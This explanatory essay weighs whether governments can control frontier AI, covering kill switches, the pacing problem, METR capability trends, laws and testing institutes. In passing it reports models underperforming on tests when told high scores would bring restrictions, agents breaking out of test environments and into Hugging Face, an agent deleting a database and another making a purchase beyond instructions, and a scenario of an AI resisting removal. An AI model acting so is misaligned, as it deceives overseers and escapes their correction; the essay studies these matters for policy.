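# Can governments control frontier AI systems? The pace of progress and the requirements of control readiness

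## What it means for a government to control an AI system

A frontier AI system is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, together with the software it acts through. Private companies build almost all of these systems. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, cites a Stanford University count in which nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 came from industry. She contrasts this with the early internet, when US federal agencies set the research agenda and defined the protocols, and private firms worked within that framework. A state that wants to direct, restrict or stop a frontier system therefore has to act on something that a company made, owns and usually runs. Many researchers, officials and AI developers doubt that states can do this, and think that states are falling further behind as the systems improve. Whether they are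 right depends a good deal on what "control" means, and people use the word in several ways.

### Weights, hosting, agents and stages

A frontier model consists of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between its simple processing units. During training, software feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

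A hosted model runs on computers that its developer (the company that trained it) or a cloud company controls. Users send requests and get answers over the internet, but they never receive the weights. The host can cut off one user or switch the model off for everyone, which is how a government order against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could take two models offline in June 2026.

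Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes such a release as irreversible. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded the weights keep them and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

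Hosting a model keeps its weights on the host's servers, but others can still copy some of its capabilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. A student does not advance the frontier, but it can end up beyond the reach of whoever controls the teacher.

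An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking many steps without a person approving each one. Extra software gives the model a memory, a web browser or the ability to run programs, and the model plans, acts, checks the result and acts again. Anyone who wants to control an agent has to consider what it can access and what it has already started, as well as the text it produces.

Models also pass through stages, and outsiders see the least of the early ones. The first big training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer may then use the model internally, for example for programming and research, long before releasing it to the public or without releasing it at all. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, and that policymakers know little about them.

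The stage matters because a lot of thinking about regulation starts from the moment of release. Kim cites the rules on genetically modified crops as a model. Governments decided which organisms could enter the food system and who had to demonstrate their safety, without trying to match the pace of the laboratories. That approach suits a product that causes harm after it is released. But Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that the AI models that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were research models that OpenAI was still testing.

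### Four conditions for government control

A government controls an AI system when it can know what the system is doing, order a change, and make the change happen in time. This requires information, legal authority, technical means, and enough time to use them.

Most of the requirements on this list have precedents in political theory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses six existing arrangements for overseeing AI against what theorists require of legitimate authority. According to Rost, correcting an AI system takes both technical safeguards and an institution with the authority to compel changes, and accountability starts with being able to observe what the overseen party does. That framework doesn't list time as a separate requirement, but it needs to be one here because an agent can finish its work while officials are still establishing who is responsible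 for stopping it.

A government that holds any three of these can still fail for want of the fourth.

Controlling an AI system requires information about what it is doing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a handful of its models had reached live computer systems during security tests. According to *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the software company ThoughtSpot, a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the open internet, while the models' instructions described a simulation. Anthropic could presumably have halted the tests at any time, but it did not know it had a reason to. If a government with full legal powers over the company had asked at the time whether the tests were isolated, Anthropic would probably have said yes, sincerely but wrongly.

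Governments can remedy only some of this ignorance by demanding documents. Rost compares frontier models with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The workings of COMPAS are a trade secret, so forced disclosure would largely solve the problem. Some frontier models, by contrast, detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Kim goes further, arguing that nobody has the relevant knowledge because even developers learn what a model can do only after building it. This seems too strong a claim about a model that testers have had for months, but about right for a model that has yet to be built.

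Legal authority means that the law allows a particular official to give the order, for a particular kind of system, on particular grounds. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) describes all three as dangerously unclear in the "kill switches" (prepared mechanisms for stopping an AI system in an emergency) that lawmakers want. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the UK government rejected calls for such a switch, which Lord Clement-Jones had proposed as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. British testers might find something alarming in a model running in a British data centre, with days to spare and engineers on site ready to shut it down as soon as they get a lawful instruction. Without a power made for the purpose, a minister would have to rely on a broad reading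 of one written for something else, and the operator could contest it.

According to TechRadar, the government replied that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a fair objection to relying on a national switch alone, but a much weaker objection to using one on the model in the British data centre.

Even a government with ample authority cannot recall an open-weight model, because the missing condition for control is technical means. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, with performance comparable to OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests, every government could read about it, any legislature was free to ban it, and no emergency forced them to rush. But nobody, including DeepSeek, could recall the copies that other people had downloaded. A ban would still deter companies and the larger download sites, but it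 would only punish people for running the model, without giving the government a way to stop them.

An example from the United States suggests why a definition of control should include time. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US officials could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. Officials would most want to do this in a fairly manageable scenario, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify. Even then, the paper concludes, neither federal nor state authorities could do it quickly within the law. If the companies involved do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to seek a court order. Delay is not the only obstacle, since Colgan and colleagues also blame legal uncertainty and technical problems. But even a judge who is certain to grant the order needs time to receive the application,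 read it and rule, and the system keeps acting in the meantime.

What counts as "in time" depends on when the effects become hard to undo. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that handles payments. If it has already sent an instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment.

Time also differs from the other three conditions because a government can use it to meet them. In two years without a crisis, a government can pass the laws it lacks, hire more testers and require developers to install missing controls, but in an afternoon it can only use what it already has. This is why disputes about government control often turn into disputes about the speed of AI progress.

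### Regulation, alignment and the developer's own control

Rules alone do not give a government control of an AI system. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to assess and reduce those risks continuously, protect the models against intruders and report serious incidents promptly. If a developer breached all of these duties, any response would depend on somebody noticing, having the power to intervene and being able to make the intervention work. Even without a rule, a minister may get a model switched off by telephoning a cooperative company.

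Alignment is a property of the model. Bengio and colleagues define it as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which they say may be those of the developer, the users, a particular community or society at large. A model could therefore be perfectly aligned with its developer while governments in other countries have no say over it. A misaligned model can also remain under human control. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, but the researchers could still have turned it off.

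Of the three, a developer's control of its own model is the closest to government control, and a government mostly has to work through it. The developer can shut down its own service without a court order, and it already knows where the computers are and has the passwords. A state without that knowledge and access has to persuade or compel the developer. This can fail because the company refuses, or because the company's own control has already failed, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face breach.

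### Loss of control and its degrees

Loss of control is a narrower and more drastic idea. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In their chapter on the subject, they instead describe regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". If a runaway agent had spread through the servers of one large cloud company, shutting down those servers might be a clear way to regain control but a ruinously expensive one, which would meet only the second definition. It makes sense to include both kinds of case by defining loss of control as any case where an AI system operates outside anyone's effective control and control is hard or impossible to regain.

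According to the same account, this can happen only if a system has the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities, but their evidence was published before December 2025. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing body, is less reassuring about what came after. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe the Hugging Face breach as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, though without the ambition to take over.

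Definitions of loss of control differ on how severe the outcome must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers a model that cheats on a test. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tried to resolve the disagreement by collecting the scenarios that researchers describe. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, but could estimate the monetary cost of only 12. From these they derived a scale with three degrees.

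- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database although its instructions forbade any changes; OpenAI's Operator agent, which a user had asked to find the cheapest option, went ahead and bought it.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. Humans eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
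- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone. The example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They draw the line between the two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for a cyberattack of national significance. Of the 12 scenarios with damage estimates, eight are bounded loss of control and four are strict loss of control.

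The scale is useful for separating incidents such as a deleted database from human extinction, but it has a weakness that matters for governments. It is supposed to measure both severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both. An agent that had copied itself across thousands of rented servers, where nobody could remove it, but had so far done little damage would be hard to classify, because by cost it looks like a deviation. Any government would surely want to know about it before the damage reached $1.4 billion.

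A government can also lack control of an AI system that someone else controls. The definition of loss of control excludes these cases because it covers only systems outside anyone's control. For example, a fraudster may run an open-weight model on a home computer, a company may use a powerful model internally and tell no one, or an operator may host a model in a country whose courts ignore foreign orders. In each case someone controls the system, but the state cannot see it or cannot stop it. These situations require neither a rogue AI nor an advance in capability, so they are much more common than loss of control.

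### Control readiness

Control readiness means having the information, authority, means and plans for government control in place and tested before they are needed. Plans replace time in this list because a government cannot save up time in advance. It can only reduce delays by deciding beforehand who calls whom and which order to issue.

Testing is as important as the other parts of readiness. Colgan and colleagues criticise current US proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid, so an emergency plan that ends with cutting the power may well fail at the last step. An exercise would reveal this before a real emergency. Even a tested plan cannot recall weights that are already public, so preparation for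 open-weight models has to come before their release.

Several bodies are each responsible for part of this. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models for the federal government. The department also administers US export controls. The Department of Homeland Security works to protect critical infrastructure and respond to national emergencies. CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests frontier models before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

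## The argument that AI progress outruns government

People who doubt that states can control frontier AI tend to argue from speed. Spelled out in full, their pacing argument goes like this:

1. The dangerous capabilities of frontier systems grow within months.
2. Laws and agencies take years.
3. Controlling a frontier system requires institutions built for systems of that kind.
4. Existing legal powers cannot fill the gap in the meantime.

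Therefore governments cannot control frontier systems.

The argument needs all four premises, but most people who make it mention only the speed of AI and the slowness of law. A slow legislature matters much less if a minister can act immediately under an existing statute.

On 27 September 2026, The New York Times concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between policymaking and technology. Its article, which The Indian Express ran as *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, drew on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. Darren Jones, a British MP who had worked on AI policy in government, told the newspaper that governments think in "time scales of years, not weeks or months". In July, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) had reported a similar finding from a United Nations panel.

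Some statements that sound like the pacing argument are about AI's effects on society rather than governments' ability to control AI systems. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters in an interview that no government is ready for what AI will do to society (*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates*, The Straits Times, 2026). His worries include jobs and addiction. A government could handle both badly and still be able to switch off any model in the country.

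### From Collingridge to the pacing problem

The worry that technology outruns government is much older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the classic version in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology while it is young, but does not yet know what harm it will do. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought its most serious problem was the dust from untarred roads. By the time a technology's harm is clear, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

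Faster legislation would not resolve the Collingridge dilemma, because parliament would only be acting sooner, while it still knew very little. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can still reverse once they know more, which is a reason to host models rather than release their weights.

Legal scholars added speed to the argument. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert popularised the name "pacing problem" with a 2011 book on the growing gap between new technologies and their legal oversight. Lyria Bennett Moses had already asked in 2007 what people mean when they say that law has fallen behind. A new technology may require a new rule, leave people unsure whether an existing rule applies, make an existing rule too broad or too narrow, or remove the reason for having it.

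Her distinctions are useful for analyzing the Hugging Face breach. The EU AI Act generally exempts research and tests before a model's release in Europe, which made it unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case, according to the Indian Express article. The rule's scope is too narrow, and lawmakers could fix that by narrowing the exemption, without having to match the speed of AI development.

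The "evidence dilemma" of Bengio and colleagues contains both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* summarises it: governments may expose citizens to harm if they act too slowly, and may write bad rules if they act without technical understanding. The AI Act had both problems. The European Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed, with facial recognition and similar uses in mind, and lawmakers later had to revise it for general-purpose models. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, now says that those who adopted it couldn't conceive of what AI can do today.

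### How fast capability grows

The most cited growth figures come from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

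In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. It also doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended.

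The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. These figures predate a March correction that lowered the estimated horizons of recent models. Four months is now the usual figure for the recent doubling time.

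UK AISI tracks cybersecurity tasks, which are more closely tied to danger. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the length of cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that newer models had exceeded that trend. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's horizon at an 80% success rate.

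In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite contains few very long tasks, and that METR often had to guess how long a human would need for them. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent rate.

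Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

For the pacing argument, the speed of growth matters more than the exact horizon of any one model, and it also seems more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people timed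 on the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

However, some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

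#### Objections from real work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this makes the charts badly misleading about actual jobs, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google. He says the task horizon for real work at OpenAI, measured at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart imply.

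OpenAI's own figures give him a good deal of support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR had estimated that a model from February could complete tasks of around 12 hours half the time. Part of the difference is probably that METR times contractors, who start with little background knowledge and need longer than staff who know the code.

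But in March the agents' success rate on those tasks had been 23%, and their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same seven months. Agents start from a lower level on real work and may improve at it more slowly, but this is still a lot of change for a legislature that considers the problem once a year.

Models' judgment may be improving more slowly. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long warned against reading too much into benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. METR's finding is a reason to doubt that AI will soon run a research laboratory, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack has worked.

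#### Forecasts of a faster pace

Some researchers expect AI to speed up its own development. Four METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded, in a 5 November report, that progress there on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models helped. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI published richer data and, on a similar metric, found that its own progress had sped up only slightly.

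Outsiders therefore can't check the larger number, but it has changed many forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also thinks that some people are overreacting, and that a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 is a bad one.

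Larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record), reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. Both forecasts are conditional on it arriving before 2100. The definition is demanding, as the AI has to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

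The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but by March this seemed much too conservative to her. The pacing argument doesn't depend on AI reaching general intelligence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have fallen far short of the institute's definition of it.

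#### Slow adoption and physical limits

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. Companies have to build products, workers have to learn to use them, and hospitals or airlines have to make sure they are safe. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. Hanania holds a related view in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* and would rather watch market indicators than capability charts.

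The September 2026 Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* adds that AI faces physical obstacles. Power and chips are scarce, and much practical knowledge isn't written down. OpenAI's Astra model drew a schematic of a jet engine for one user, but nobody has seen it set up and staff a factory to build one.

These are good reasons to expect the economic effects to come slowly. They are weaker reasons to think that governments have time, because the Hugging Face breach came from research models that no customer had adopted, and an attack over the internet doesn't require a new factory.

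Slow adoption can even widen the gap, because governments are among the slow adopters. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* notes that private-sector job listings in the United States are four times as likely to be AI-related as public-sector ones. If companies use AI to work faster and the officials who supervise them don't, the officials can fall further behind.

### How long laws take

Measured from proposal to enforcement, recent laws vary widely.

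| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Duties begin | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from August 2026 | 5 years 3 months to enforcement |
| EU AI Act, first of the postponed high-risk rules | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
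| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The California and New York laws both require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The one-year figure for California somewhat understates how long the state took. The same senator had proposed a stricter bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed, and counting from that bill the process took 23 months.

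In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires audits of frontier developers starting in 2028, about 18 months later. If horizons double every four months, they will double 4.5 times in those 18 months, growing about 23-fold before the first compulsory audit. If they double every seven months, they will double about 2.6 times and grow about sixfold.

This does not mean that models become 23 times as dangerous, because task length measures how hard work is, and hard work can be harmless. Rewriting a company's accounting software might take a programmer a month, while deleting the company's database takes seconds. Danger also depends on what the model can reach, what its users want and whether it follows instructions. Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the use. It is far too low for an agent running a power station, but a criminal who can attack a thousand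 companies may be content with 1%.

The calculation can show whether AI models will be able to carry out a given attack before audits begin. Suppose that the attack would take an expert 100 hours, that AI finds it about as hard as other 100-hour tasks, and that the best models can manage 16-hour tasks when the law is signed. The length of task they can manage must then double about 2.6 times. If each doubling takes four months, the models can carry out the attack half the time in under 11 months, long before the audits begin. If each takes seven months, they reach that level in about 18 and a half months, shortly after the audits begin.

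#### How much of the delay is a choice

The Illinois legislature could have picked an earlier date. The EU, by contrast, has postponed rules it had already adopted. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law moved the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Some of this time is useful, since auditors need to train and companies need to prepare, but The New York Times also blames fears about European competitiveness for the delay.

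The US Congress is an even clearer case. In April 2026 Representative Lori Trahan read that Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for the public. During votes that day she spoke to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and the two quickly drafted a bill to require safety tests. Five months later the bill was stuck. Some members wanted to wait for the midterm elections, others didn't want to restrain an industry that President Trump wanted to leave alone, and companies lobbied hard. According to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), the chairman of the responsible House committee doesn't expect a vote before 2027.

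In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the same diagnosis for international rules. They say that governments have failed to coordinate because the United States and China put national advantage first and other countries fear losing access to the technology. Better foresight would not fix this. They expect governments to make rapid progress only after a crisis that makes inaction too damaging.

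Governments have moved quickly after disasters. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a treaty requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents. But more than two months after the Hugging Face breach, Congress had no vote planned, so the crisis that is supposed to prompt legislation may have to be considerably worse.

A political delay leaves people exposed to an unsafe model for just as long as a technical one, but the remedies differ. If legislators could not write rules faster, the only way to close the gap between AI progress and regulation would be to slow AI down, as some developers now propose. If legislators could write rules faster but choose not to, it is more accurate to say that governments have so far chosen not to control AI than that they cannot.

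### Whether control needs new institutions

Governments can sometimes set up an agency in months. The British government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 and by November had turned it into what is now UK AISI. It could do this in seven months because it gave the new body no power to compel anyone.

The AI Act's defenders think a general law can also keep up with particular systems. In the New York Times article, they say its authors designed it to evolve, and that regulators can demand information, appoint outside experts and order fixes. Without a new act, the Commission can also change the threshold of computing power above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the law who resigned from the Commission in 2024, says the people behind it wanted to pass it first and think about implementation later.

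Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a compromise between building everything anew and relying on what exists. In their case studies of the financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic, fast action worked best where institutions, experts and monitoring were already in place, even if the institutions were not designed for the exact event. WannaCry led governments to strengthen national cyber authorities, many of which already existed.

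Existing powers have also worked better than the pacing argument suggests. Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Italy's data protection authority used a European privacy law that had applied since 2018 to order the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy, made changes and restored it about four weeks after the order. In the United States, a government order took two of Anthropic's frontier models offline in June 2026. Congress had passed no law on the safety of such models, so officials must have relied on powers they already had. The Hindustan Times column cites the government's reviews of planned releases since June as evidence that the companies are not out of control.

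Defenders of the pacing argument can reply that officials acted quickly where an old law happened to cover the case. Italy's authority needed a privacy violation to act, so it would have had no grounds to stop a model that helped people make weapons but handled their data lawfully.

Existing powers are also limited by the technical means of enforcing them. Ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the same Italian authority ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order came even faster than the one against OpenAI, but it applied to DeepSeek's own chatbot, and Italians could still download the model's weights.

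## Staff, expertise and access to models

Passing laws faster would not help much if nobody in government understood the systems those laws covered. Kim argues that governments lost sight of where frontier AI is heading because they stayed out of building it. If she is right, public institutions lack capacity that new legal powers alone will not supply.

Capacity consists of people who understand frontier models, money to pay them, computers to run tests on, security clearances for work on secret threats, and access to the models themselves. Legal authority is separate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that CAISI, the American testing body, could fully understand a dangerous model and still be unable to stop its release, because nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed its findings. A regulator with sweeping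 powers but no engineers could order a developer to fix a model but could not tell whether the fix had worked.

### Budgets, staff and pay

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

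The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than CAISI. Its website lists funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The two funding ratios differ mainly because AP leaves out the loan.

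American proposals for CAISI's annual budget vary by a factor of five.

| Annual amount | What it would pay for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | CAISI under a bill that would establish it in law, which the House science committee approved in June 2026 | FedScoop |
| $26 million | Basic tests and standards | IFP |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | Everything that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan asks of CAISI on readiness | IFP |
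| about $100 million | What the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need | FedScoop |

Obernolte proposed the higher figure in committee but withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million.

These estimates come from IFP, which wants CAISI to grow, but even $84 million is only about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The United States seems well able to afford this. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does.

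Money matters mostly because of pay. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025, or about $350,000 per person with overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would cover about 43 people, with nothing left for large computing bills. Special hiring rules allow higher salaries for senior researchers, but Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

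Britain has similar difficulties despite its larger budget. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures that frustrate staff, and slow security clearances that can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. These delays can prevent an institute from using the expertise it has hired.

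### Why a tester can be smaller than a developer

According to the same article, many more people work on advancing AI than on preventing catastrophic risks from it, and public safety teams grow more slowly than private research. This is only suggestive evidence that governments are outmatched, because testing a model takes far fewer resources than building one. AP compares AI testing with the crash tests run by the US highway safety agency, which doesn't need a car factory to run them.

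An AI tester likewise only has to run the finished model, not train it. In IFP's budget for CAISI, computing costs 8% as much as staff and overheads. The main expense is staff time, because testers have to try different supporting software to find out what a model can do at its best, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed.

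Agents make testing harder. Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical of benchmarks, told AP that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake it made along the way. If testers have to check every step, their work grows with the number of steps, even if the number of models stays the same.

IFP expects that CAISI could reduce its engineering effort after a first wave of work, because finished tests can run "for many years" before they need major updates. This seems optimistic, given how soon METR ran short of tasks that the best models fail. Some tests, such as those for hidden backdoors in foreign models, may last longer, but a budget that assumes most tests will last for many years is probably too low.

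Governments also have one advantage over developers, which is their access to classified information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon is correct, for example, a tester needs to know the right answer, which may be a state secret that a company can't simply buy.

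### What access the institutes get

The US government gets access to models through voluntary agreements. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums promising access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, and by then the two earlier agreements had been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

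An executive order of June 2026 provides for another voluntary framework, under which the government would get access to certain frontier models 30 days before their wider release. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the administration shortened this period from 90 days in an earlier draft after industry objected. Thirty days is plenty of time to run existing tests, but rather short for designing new ones when a model does something unexpected.

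These arrangements also depend on a release date, so the 30-day window never opens for a model that a company uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models of this kind. A company might still volunteer such a model for testing, but it decides when, and it may not know that anything is wrong.

What testers can learn also depends on which version of a model they get. Tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while tests with them off or relaxed show what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release (*Artificial Intelligence*, Westminster Brief, 2026). Fable 5 is the restricted consumer version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so testers could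 examine the model with tighter and looser limits.

This access looked much less secure three months later, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

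On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

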